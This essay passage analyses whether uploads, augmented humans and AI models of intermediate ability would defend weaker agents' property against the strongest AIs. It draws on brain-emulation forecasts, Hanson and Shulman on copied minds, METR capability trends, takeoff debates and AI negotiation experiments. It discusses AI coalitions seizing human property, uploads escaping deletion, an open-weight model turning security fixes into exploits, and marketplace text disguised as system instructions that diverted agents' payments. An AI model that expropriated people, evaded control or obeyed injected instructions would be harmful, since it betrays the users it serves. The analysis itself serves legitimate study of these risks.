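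The Cherokee are the hardest case for Assadi, because they had dealt with the United States through treaties for decades and had used its courts, so they weren't strangers it had suddenly met. He allowed on the podcast that humans might end up like the Cherokee, with less than they were owed but still something, if they denied AIs all rights and then fought a war with them. But the Cherokee didn't lose their land in a war with the United States, and in 1814 they had fought on its side under Andrew Jackson.

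## Uploads and augmented humans as intermediate agents

Uploads and augmented humans have the most obvious reasons of any agents between ordinary humans and the strongest AIs to side with the weakest, since they began as ordinary humans or grew up among them. But uploads don't exist yet, and nobody knows how to make a healthy adult much more intelligent. They can protect the weakest agents' property only if they arrive before it is taken.

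### How close is brain emulation?

The largest brain anyone has fully mapped is a fruit fly's. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* maps the whole brain and nerve cord of one male fly, which contain about 166,700 neurons. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a software replica of a 139,255-neuron fly brain to a simulated body. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the simulated fly walks and grooms itself but can't form memories, because the model has no rules for changing its connections.

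In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics chips. Max Schons, who led a recent review of the field, describes the result in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed. The researchers guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, and the scan was far too coarse to show single neurons.

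Schons expects a good emulation of a fly or a small fish in three to eight years. If that works, he thinks the first convincing mouse emulation might arrive in the 2030s and cost about $1 billion, and the first human one might arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation.

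Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so they wouldn't be copies of anyone in particular. The same is true of the AI model in a project that Stanford University announced in November 2026. The project will train the model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Such a model might predict brain activity well, but it wouldn't be the woman's brother.

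AI that can do most human work will probably arrive before uploads. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, expects artificial general intelligence within 20 years and probably within five to ten. It estimates that even with that AI's help, emulating a particular person would take about another six months if everything went right, and could easily take more than a year. Laboratories would still have to slice, stain and photograph the brain, and scanning a whole brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes. The process would destroy the brain, so the woman's late brother is more likely to be uploaded than she is.

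A delay of a few years or even decades might not matter to a woman living in 2100, but the price of running an emulation might. The memo estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 H100 AI chips, at $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. The emulation might run at up to five times human speed, well short of the 1,000 times that Hanson expects. Even if the price fell a thousandfold, the brother would need $350,000 a year to stay awake.

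The same 20,000 chips could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. An AI that was short of hardware might therefore take the brother's chips before his sister's field. He would have good reason to fear expropriation but very little power to resist it. By the memo's count, 1% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2027 could run only about 50 uploads.

### Implants and embryos

Augmented humans don't need a data centre, but present implants only replace abilities that people have lost or lack. In November 2026 Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain implant company, said that American regulators had allowed it to begin its first pivotal trial, a late-stage test that could support an application to sell the device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company has worked with more than 30 participants. Neuralink's *Clinical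 Trials* lists studies of computer control and speech, and a planned one on vision, all for people with severe disabilities. Vance writes in *The Merge* that Musk thinks humans and machines will become one, but being able to move a cursor by thought doesn't make a person better at designing power stations.

Parents can already pay to choose among embryos by predicted intelligence. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that Nucleus's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, though several organisations question its accuracy. If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest, choosing the highest would gain roughly seven points over choosing at random. A child from an embryo chosen today would turn 18 in about 2045.

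Gene editing might eventually do more. For now, the startup Origin Genomics is trying to show that it can safely repair disease-causing genes (Stein 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). Edited children would take just as long to grow up. They might also come mostly from rich families, since some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't (D'Agostino 2026, *Optimized Offspring*). That could help the woman, because heirs to large fortunes have their own reasons to want secure property.

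### The Age of Em

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) assumes that uploads, or ems, arrive before other AI can do most work. Employers copy the workers who suit them best, so most ems descend from a few hundred very productive people. The copies compete for jobs until their wages barely cover the cost of running them. Biological humans can't compete at those wages, so they live on their investments.

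They could live very well. Hanson thinks the world economy might double every month or faster. After a year of monthly doublings, $1,000 in shares that kept pace would be worth about $4 million. In a 2016 debate with Hanson on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan called the growth forecast the book's "single craziest claim". He expected zoning, regulation and resource shortages to prevent such growth. Hanson replied that similar obstacles had delayed farming and industry but hadn't stopped them.

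In *The Age of Em*, Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that humans can become the retirees of this new world. Ems may hesitate to rob or kill humans if both groups depend on the same legal, financial and political systems, and if many ems keep direct social ties to ordinary humans. This is close to his 1994 argument for peace with uploads. However, he told Caplan that the age of em would last only a year or two and that he could say little about what came next.

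Caplan thought even a year was too long. If each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, and ems lived through millennia in one human year, he put the risk at around 40% per human year, which assumes about 100 generations. With ems running at 1,000 times human speed and 30-year generations, there would be about 33 generations and the risk would be about 15%. That yearly risk would still be too high for a woman who hopes to keep her field for decades.

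Hanson's hope about social ties also fits badly with his account of where ems come from. If 300 people supplied nearly all the working ems and each had 50 close relatives and friends, at most 15,000 people out of eight billion would have a close personal tie to one of the original minds. Ems could make new human friends, but an hour's phone call would feel like almost six weeks to an em running at 1,000 times human speed. The em could make a slower copy of itself to take the call, but then the copy would have the friendship instead of the faster em.

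Fear of precedent would also be weak if biological humans owned most of the em economy for a while, as Hanson thinks they could. If humans owned 80% of the wealth and ems owned 20%, seizing the humans' share would make the ems five times as rich. By the rule used for Assadi's AIs, and assuming that later robbers would take the loot too, an em should hold back only if joining in raised its risk of losing everything by more than 80 percentage points.

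In this world, working ems are the strongest agents and retired ems are in the middle. The retirees live on savings, as the woman does, but if they cut expenses by running at human speed, they won't notice a plot any sooner than she does.

### Many copies, few agents

Hanson's ems are separate individuals who can disagree about whether to rob humans. But Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related uploads whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

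The argument begins with a way to get more work out of the same hardware. Someone saves an upload at its most alert, copies it for each short task, and deletes the copy when the task is done. An upload that wanted to keep living would try to escape, but a member of a superorganism would accept deletion because another copy would carry on. If wages barely covered hardware rent, even a modest gain in productivity would let the willing copies outbid the others.

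The same method would produce copies that could trust one another. A group could test a saved mind thoroughly, observe its software and keep the version whose loyalties the group liked. It could then replace each working copy with a fresh one before experience changed the working copy's values. Shulman thought billions of such copies could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force.

This would undermine Grace's hope that large numbers make a conspiracy difficult. Suppose there are 300 equally powerful lineages, each with a million copies. To get a majority, a plotter would need more than 150 million copies if each copy decides for itself, but only 151 lineages if each lineage acts as one.

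Deletion also weakens Assadi's argument, because a copy that agrees to be deleted after an hour has no old age to save for. The lineage as a whole might still own property and fear that a more productive one will replace it, so the fear of being next would remain, but among 300 agents instead of 300 million.

Threats of destruction might not deter a superorganism very well, either. In Shulman's example, one country can wipe out another by striking first, but will lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Ordinary people would consider that a catastrophe. A superorganism could replace the lost copies on hardware taken from the enemy, and would see their deaths as much like routine deletion. It would still care about losing valuable hardware, so the weaker AIs' threat to blow up their data centre would still deter it to some extent.

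Shulman also described how superorganisms that distrust each other could enforce a treaty. Each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams. The teams could send only short, public messages and would regularly be reset to an earlier saved state, so the copies couldn't take secrets back to their own superorganisms. He noted that such methods could uphold a liberal constitution or create a permanent tyranny. The treaty could protect the woman's field if humans helped to write it, but if only the superorganisms did, they could promise to spare one another and take the field together.

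Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that organisms and firms often achieve strong loyalty on a small scale, while nations and species achieve much less. Copies adapt to their different jobs, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A single mind that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist. He thought that property, contracts and trade would deliver most of the gains more efficiently, and that ems would need property rights anyway to stop copies of other people from robbing or enslaving them.

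Hanson conceded that employers might use copies of one intensely trained em for each range of tasks, and that these copies would coordinate a bit better because they shared values. He saw no reason for this to spread to much larger scales, and he may be right, but coordination within one range of tasks could be enough to cause trouble. For example, all the police might be copies of one officer. If each officer has a 70% chance of refusing an order to clear humans off their land, a majority of 101 officers who decide independently will almost certainly refuse. But if all 101 are copies who decide alike, there is a 30% chance that they all obey.

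So it would matter a great deal who that officer was. Shulman recommended selecting, testing and cultivating early emulations for benevolence, because they might shape everything that followed.

### Whose side would the brother take?

If the strongest AIs proposed to take all land belonging to biological humans, the upload of the woman's brother would presumably object, because he remembers growing up beside the field. How strongly he objects may depend on the quality of the copy. According to the 2026 memo, an emulation with slightly wrong rules for how its connections change might resemble a person after long drug use, recognisable but with altered emotions and personality, so the brother's upload could remember his sister perfectly but care less about her.

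Property from before the upload gives him a less sentimental reason to defend her claim to the field. If he inherited shares from the same parents, his claim to them rests on the same wills and registers as hers, and a rule that cancelled titles from the biological era would cancel his too. He has this reason only if the law lets him keep the shares after he becomes software, which present law doesn't do by default. Humans who refused him ownership would lose one of their better allies. Copying could also weaken the reason. If he made a thousand copies and only one kept the shares, the other 999 would lose nothing under such a rule.

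He also has to guess which owners the AIs will exclude. He is safe if they exclude only those with biological brains, but if they exclude minds of human origin, or owners whose work nobody needs, he will be excluded along with his sister. According to the memo's forecast, AI will do almost any mental work better and more cheaply than uploads, which would make him another rentier. An upload in Hanson's world would have more power to help her, but because its work would be in demand, it would have less reason to think it would be excluded next.

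The AIs could exploit his need for hardware by offering him cheap computing for a century if he raised no objection, or by proposing to put his servers on the field. He may also stop thinking of himself as a biological woman's brother. At five times human speed he would live through 50 years in ten of hers, and many of his friends might be software.

Selection could change the population of uploads even if no individual upload changed its mind. Suppose there are equal numbers of two versions of the brother, one that makes time for his family and one that works instead. If employers make 5% more copies of the version that works in each round of copying, the version that makes time for his family will be less than 1% of the total after 100 rounds. Shulman feared that this kind of competition could eventually produce a population with quite inhuman values.

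Augmented humans have fewer of these problems. Nobody can copy them, and most would have ordinary parents or friends. They also need air, food and somewhere to live, so an AI that made the Earth unfit for the woman would make it unfit for them too. They may quarrel with ordinary humans over money and status, but if property rights came to depend on whether an owner was biological or artificial, they couldn't easily join the artificial side.

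### Could people keep up?

Upgrading came up on AXRP because it threatens Assadi's argument. If developers can keep improving every existing AI, no AI has to expect to become obsolete, so AIs have much less reason to fear being expropriated next. Assadi responded by asking why humans couldn't also be upgraded continuously, so that they could keep taking part in the economy.

Filan thought AIs would be easier to upgrade than humans. Developers can record an AI's training data and inspect all its artificial neurons, and they might design it from the start to accept improvements, which evolution didn't do with brains. Assadi then asked about uploads, which Filan counts as human and which would share some of an AI's advantages. Filan replied that even an upload has a brain that nobody designed from scratch. He admitted that this was speculative, since AI systems have so far tended to become bigger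 and more confusing.

Shulman suggested that experimenters might improve uploads despite that confusion by making thousands of copies, altering each one differently, keeping the best and deleting the rest. He expected most alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. A superorganism might accept those odds, but the woman probably wouldn't, because she has only one brain.

If Filan is right, AIs could stay useful indefinitely while biological humans fell behind. That would be the worst combination for the humans, because they would already be obsolete while the intermediate AIs had no reason to fear becoming obsolete themselves.

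In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom also questions whether someone who had changed enough to keep up would still be human. The woman might not mind ceasing to be human if she remained herself and kept her field. But upgrading would protect her by moving her out of the weakest group. Anyone who refused to upgrade would remain in that group, which would have fewer members and less total wealth.

In a footnote to the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that augmented humans could not compete with superintelligences. They add that people could hold back AI development and work on human augmentation instead, then let the smarter humans "sort out this mess". Under this plan, augmented humans would solve the problem before superintelligence existed, so they wouldn't have to defend anybody's property against it.

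That requires a long pause. If a ban on advanced AI had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have only about a 36% chance of lasting 20 years. By then, children from embryos chosen at the start would be about 19. Methods that worked on adults would shorten the wait. Uploads might take as little as six months to build once AI was good enough to help, but the pause would then have to begin when AI was already dangerous. The memo estimates a roughly 1% chance that emulations are useful for safety and countries agree on such a pause.

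## AI systems in 2026 and the speed of progress

Uploads and augmented humans may arrive too late to help the woman with the field, but AI systems at several levels of capability already exist. At the end of 2026, the strongest are models that developers use internally and haven't released. Next come the best models that anyone can pay to use, then open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and then small models that fit on a home computer. The gaps between these levels matter a great deal, and so does who controls each one.

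### The gaps in months

According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, as of late May the best open-weight models released since January 2026 had been about four months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI compares this to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer for some skills. Open-weight models were about seven months behind in September at reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, and six to seven months behind in October at hacking. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that the British government's AI testing institute put the hacking lag at four to seven months.

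Models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that they took a year or less to match the performance of the best models.

Benchmarks may understate the gap between weaker and stronger models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. A short lag can also mean a large gap in capability if the leaders are improving quickly. According to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of AI capability in June, matching a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 60.

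One developer can offer models at several capability levels at once. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) scored Google's new model at 53 at the end of September, compared with 41 for the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash and 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's previous large model. Models with nearly equal scores can also differ widely in price. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53 at $3.26 per task, while its GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52 at about $0.74, less than a quarter of the price.

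The lead of unreleased models over public ones is harder to measure. In Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford says the unreleased models are more powerful but doesn't give a gap in months.

### From months to step ratios

Suppose the power of the best AI doubles every D months, and another system is L months behind. The leader has gone through L/D more doublings, so the step ratio between them is

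2^(L/D).

If both systems keep improving at the same speed, the ratio stays the same however strong they become. If progress becomes twice as fast while the lag in months stays the same, the ratio is squared.

The best-known doubling time in AI is for models' time horizons, which are measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task that a model should complete with a given reliability, such as half the time, where length is how long a human expert would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024.

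The table gives the step ratio for these two doubling times and for a much slower one, assuming power doubles as fast as the time horizon.

| Lag | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 months | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 months | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 4.1 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 12 months | 17 | 10 | 2.0 |

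When the lag equals the doubling time, the ratio is 2, and the top level outweighs all the lower ones together if each level has one agent. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a four-month lag is already past that point. If there are only three levels, the lag has to be shorter than about two and a half months for the lower two to outweigh the top.

A model with twice the time horizon can finish tasks twice as long, but it won't necessarily win twice as many conflicts, and nobody has measured how fast power doubles. If power grew as the square root of the time horizon, the leader would have about 1.5 times the power of a model four months behind, compared with about 4.7 times if power grew as the square. So the same four-month lag could leave room for a coalition against the leader or rule one out.

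The time horizon is an uneven measure even of capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AIs than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Judgment is also harder to measure. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

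The doubling time seems fairly reliable. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but this matters less here because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor cancels out of the step ratio.

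Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a more serious objection. He compared estimates based on METR's work with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times the horizon OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend implied. If Naam is right, D is longer in real work than on benchmarks, and the levels are closer together than the middle column suggests.

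### Copies and hardware

The formula compares one copy of each system. A weaker AI can make up for a lag by running more copies. If power rises in proportion to the number of copies, each doubling of its hardware offsets one doubling time of lag. With D at 3.6 months, a company with four times the leader's hardware could be 7.2 months behind and still match the leader's power.

A shortage of computing power handicaps small owners much more than the lag does. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's heaviest users of coding agents use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day. Someone who spent $23 a day on the same agents would get a thousandth as much work done. By the formula, that's like being three years behind. Wildeford's rough guess is that AI companies run their models with 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users, which is equivalent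 to a lag of about four years. An AI that had to pay for its computing from modest savings would be in the same position, even if the model itself were up to date.

Copies don't always add up like this, because if a model can't find the flaw in a design, a thousand copies of it may all miss the flaw. But an agent sometimes needs very little hardware to do serious damage. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Agents at a level that would lose any open conflict might therefore still have the destructive power that Trammell and Patel describe.

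In the coalition game, the outcome could depend heavily on how far unreleased models are ahead of the best public ones. Suppose open-weight models are four months behind the best public models, home-computer models are twelve months behind, power doubles every 3.6 months and each level counts as one agent. If the unreleased models are three months ahead, they have 53% of the power and take everything. If their lead is between about 60 and 70 days, nobody loses anything, because the home-computer models are just strong enough to be pivotal. If it is slightly less than 60 days, the other three levels eliminate the home-computer models. Developers don't publish this lead, so the home-computer models couldn't tell whether they were safe.

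### How fast will takeoff be?

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about the speed of AI progress on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Yudkowsky expected that an AI that could improve its own design would also get better at making improvements, and he compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. He thought a single project might then quickly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson thought progress came from many small innovations, most of which spread. He expected projects that shared or bought one another's work to outdo a project that tried to make everything itself.

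Yudkowsky expected D to become so short that even a small lag would be decisive, while Hanson expected sharing to keep L short. Developments since then partly support both views. Rival developers have mostly stayed within months of one another, as Hanson would have predicted, but their progress has come from large general models rather than a market in many specialised parts.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known case for a slow takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. His main argument was that many people will be trying to build useful AI, so before anyone builds a powerful system, somebody will have built a slightly worse version that has already changed the world. Yudkowsky's side can point to the evolution of humans from apes,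 which gave one species a sudden and enormous advantage. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build a civilisation, whereas AI developers are trying to build useful systems all along.

This favors a smooth gradient, because it puts a series of slightly weaker systems behind the strongest one. How much it helps depends on which quantity power grows with. If power grew with world output, a six-month lag would give a step ratio of only 1.09 during the four-year doubling and 1.41 during the one-year doubling. In Hanson's economy of uploads, where output doubles every month, the same lag would give a ratio of 64.

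Kokotajlo used this kind of reasoning in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) to argue that slow takeoff is less reassuring than people thought, because a leader can gain control of the world even if takeoff lasts for years. As AI speeds up research, a lead of the same number of months becomes a larger lead in technology. In the past, a country one year ahead of its rivals had only slightly better weapons. If research went thirty times as fast, that year might equal thirty years of weapons development at the old pace. A slow takeoff makes intermediate agents more likely to exist, but they matter only if they stay close enough to the leader.

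### The feedback parameter

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth have tried to model when AI research would become self-sustaining. Assadi calls their model the most sophisticated one of this process. It depends on a parameter r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and fizzles out if r is below 1.

Software progress speeds up if AI researchers improve faster than the research problems get harder. Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time their software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips do research twice as fast. But the next doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, so it takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. At r = 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. At r = 1, they all take equally long, and at r = 0.5, each takes twice as long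 as the last.

Whether the gradient stretches or contracts therefore depends on r. Suppose that power follows software efficiency, which initially takes 3.6 months to double, and that a follower stays four months behind. At r = 2, the step ratio rises from about 2.2 to about 5.3 in just over nine months. At r = 0.5, it falls to about 1.4 in just under eleven. The weakest agents would be much better off if progress slowed down, and it wouldn't need to stop.

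Estimates of r are noisy. Assadi most trusts the estimate for Stockfish, a chess program, because it uses a continuous record of changes to the program instead of a rough proxy for research effort. That estimate is also the lowest. He thinks the recent r for AI is about equally likely to be above or below 1. But past AI progress also relied on more chips and more data. In a software explosion, the chips would be fixed and the AIs would have to generate the data themselves, which is possible for chess but not for geography. Assadi therefore puts the chance of a software explosion at 5 to 10%.

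### What AI was doing for AI research in 2026

Assadi last edited his essay in January 2026, and the evidence since then is less favorable to his argument. In November METR published the results of an investigation inside Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, METR found that capabilities there had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and that AI had probably caused most of the speed-up. METR also saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence about what caused the speed-up.

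Outsiders can't easily check these findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The absence of strong diminishing returns would be some evidence for a high r, but Anthropic was presumably also adding chips and data, so this absence doesn't show what would happen if software alone could improve.

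In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. According to Udinmwen, by November OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help, but failing 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs its models.

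Google DeepMind's October report, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI had automated some parts of the work, but humans remained involved. On 29 November, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, a major factor in the company's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He did not claim that the process runs without people (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026).

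The two statements could both be true. AI could have done a lot of the work on the new models while a slower step, such as waiting for a large training run, still limited the speed of progress. The situation may also have changed between the report and the interview. A chief executive describing a run of successful products has less reason to be careful than someone writing a safety report, so the October finding probably deserves more weight for the period it covers.

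AI that speeds up research at only one company could be worse for the gradient than AI that speeds it up everywhere. If two developers start out equally strong, but one's systems double in power every 3.6 months and the other's every 1.8, the faster developer will be about ten times as strong as the slower one after a year. METR's result for Anthropic and Google's result for itself are based on different measures, so they don't establish a difference of this size. But if they reflect a real difference in speed, Hanson's expectation that rivals would stay close together is more doubtful than it was in 2025.

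### Who are the agents?

The calculations so far have treated each level as a separate agent, but today's levels mostly aren't separate, because the same few companies own both the best unreleased models and the best public ones. In the earlier example with a three-month secret lead, a company that controlled both of the top levels would have 83% of the power instead of 53%.

Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, about one every twelve days. By the formula, systems twelve days apart have a step ratio of only 1.08, which looks like a smooth gradient. But the four models differ partly in their trade-off between speed and depth, and all of them belong to Google, so none could join a coalition against Google's wishes without first escaping its control.

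Copies are a further complication, because millions of people may be using one model at the same moment, and every copy has the same weights, the numbers that training produces. The copies see different conversations and don't share memories by default, but they have the same dispositions, so a proposal that appealed to one would probably appeal to most of the others. Shulman had to imagine a long selection process to get uploads that trusted one another this much, while developers get something like it whenever they run multiple copies of a model.

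Open-weight models are the best candidates for an independent middle of the gradient. Thousands of people and companies run them on their own machines, and the developer can't switch them off or recall them. Users can also remove their safeguards, which makes the models more independent but more dangerous. This part of the gradient may not last. Interconnects expects Chinese open-weight developers to run short of money and the effects on their models to show up three to nine months later. If the lag grew from four months to ten, the step ratio would rise from 2.2 to 6.9.

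Even these models act mostly for their users. In 2026 the parties who could seize the woman's field would be people, companies and governments, with AI as part of their power. Unlike present systems, Assadi's A AIs would have to last long enough to worry about old age, and they would have to own something.

### What happens to old models

Developers replace their models every few months, and an old model usually falls out of use soon afterwards. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Paying subscribers who were fond of the old model complained, so OpenAI brought it back within days, but it withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026. Such users may help an obsolete AI, but this protection differs from the one Assadi describes.

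Anthropic has gone further than most. In November 2025 it promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences about future models, without promising to act on them. It followed this process with Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying users. After the model expressed interest in continuing to write, Anthropic gave it a newsletter.

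For most retired models, Anthropic's promise means storage, so they are inactive, unlike human pensioners. An AI that expected this kind of retirement would have reason to care whether Anthropic survives and keeps its promise, but little reason to care about savings it could never spend.

A developer can't fully retire an open-weight model, because anybody can keep it running. But few people have a reason to, since a newer model will usually do more with the same chips. So old models mostly fall out of use without anyone deciding to retire them.

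### The law on AI property

No AI system legally owns anything, and recent legal developments have mostly confirmed this. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler wanted to register a picture with his AI system as its author. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled in March 2025 that an author has to be human, partly because American law initially gives the copyright to the author and a machine can't own property. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

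Some legislators want to explicitly deny AI systems legal personhood or the right to own property. Utah passed a law in 2024 that stops its courts and agencies from recognising an AI as a legal person. Ohio's House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient and forbid them to own property, run companies or marry. Support for letting AI systems own property has come mainly from scholars and essayists, such as Salib, Goldstein and Assadi.

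People can partly work around the law. Truth Terminal, a chatbot that became popular with cryptocurrency traders in 2024, at one point had a digital wallet worth millions of dollars. But its creator, Andy Ayrey, had to look after the money, which the chatbot didn't legally own. A trust or company could similarly spend money for an AI's benefit, but only while the humans running it cooperated.

Claggett's Ohio bill is meant to stop companies from blaming their software for harm that it causes. A legislature could do that by making owners liable, without addressing what an AI may own. The bill instead writes the dividing line that worries Grace into law, and it defines AI so broadly that the upload of the woman's brother might well count as AI.

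## Experiments with AI agents of unequal ability

People have begun letting AI systems buy and sell on their behalf, and researchers have built simulated towns in which AI agents can rob and kill. These experiments give some evidence of how agents of unequal ability treat each other, but most of them include no agents of intermediate ability.

### What a weaker agent costs its user

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models haggle over real electronic devices, vehicles and properties. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer was told to stay within a budget. The researchers used 50 products and five budget levels, and stopped any negotiation that reached 30 rounds.

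They then treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and three others as weak, and compared outcomes in 39 negotiations that ended in a deal regardless of which models took part. The table shows how much worse a user did when a weak model negotiated for them against DeepSeek-R1 than when DeepSeek-R1 negotiated for both sides.

| Weaker model | Extra paid as buyer | Revenue lost as seller |
|---|---|---|
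| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.1% | 6.9% |

The loss tends to grow with the gap in ability, but not evenly. Doubling the size of the Qwen model roughly halved the buyer's loss but reduced the seller's by less than a tenth. In another test, with six Qwen models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the bigger models got better deals as both buyers and sellers. The seller's losses are measured as percentages of the price, which understates the lost profit. A seller who paid 70 for goods and sells them for 86 instead of 100 loses 14% of the price but nearly half of the profit.

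If her tenants' agents outbargained hers to this extent, the woman with the field would collect perhaps 7 to 14% less rent and pay slightly more for what she bought. These would be bad bargains rather than expropriation, because she could refuse any of them and still own the field.

Some of the failures are harder to classify. As a buyer, Qwen2.5-7B broke its budget about 12% of the time, and as a seller it accepted prices below cost about 8% of the time. In both cases, the agent consented to deals its user had forbidden. Some buyers also revealed their budget when the seller asked, and then agreed to pay more than the retail price.

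Deception can cost much more. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. Some businesses used fake awards, invented reviews or text disguised as system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never fell for these tricks. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models were much easier to fool, and the disguised instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. A customer tricked in this way hasn't really consented, so this is much closer to theft than a 2% overpayment.

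Every model that Bansal and colleagues tested, including the most capable, strongly favoured the first offer it received, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones. In such a market, uploads as fast as Hanson expects could take most of a slower agent's customers without offering anything better.

### Did anyone notice?

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether people can tell when a weaker agent represents them. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each got $100 and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents traded in four parallel markets without further human help. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in two markets. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The employees later exchanged the goods from one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals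 worth just over $4,000.

For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences were about 13% and 12% of the mean price, which was about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

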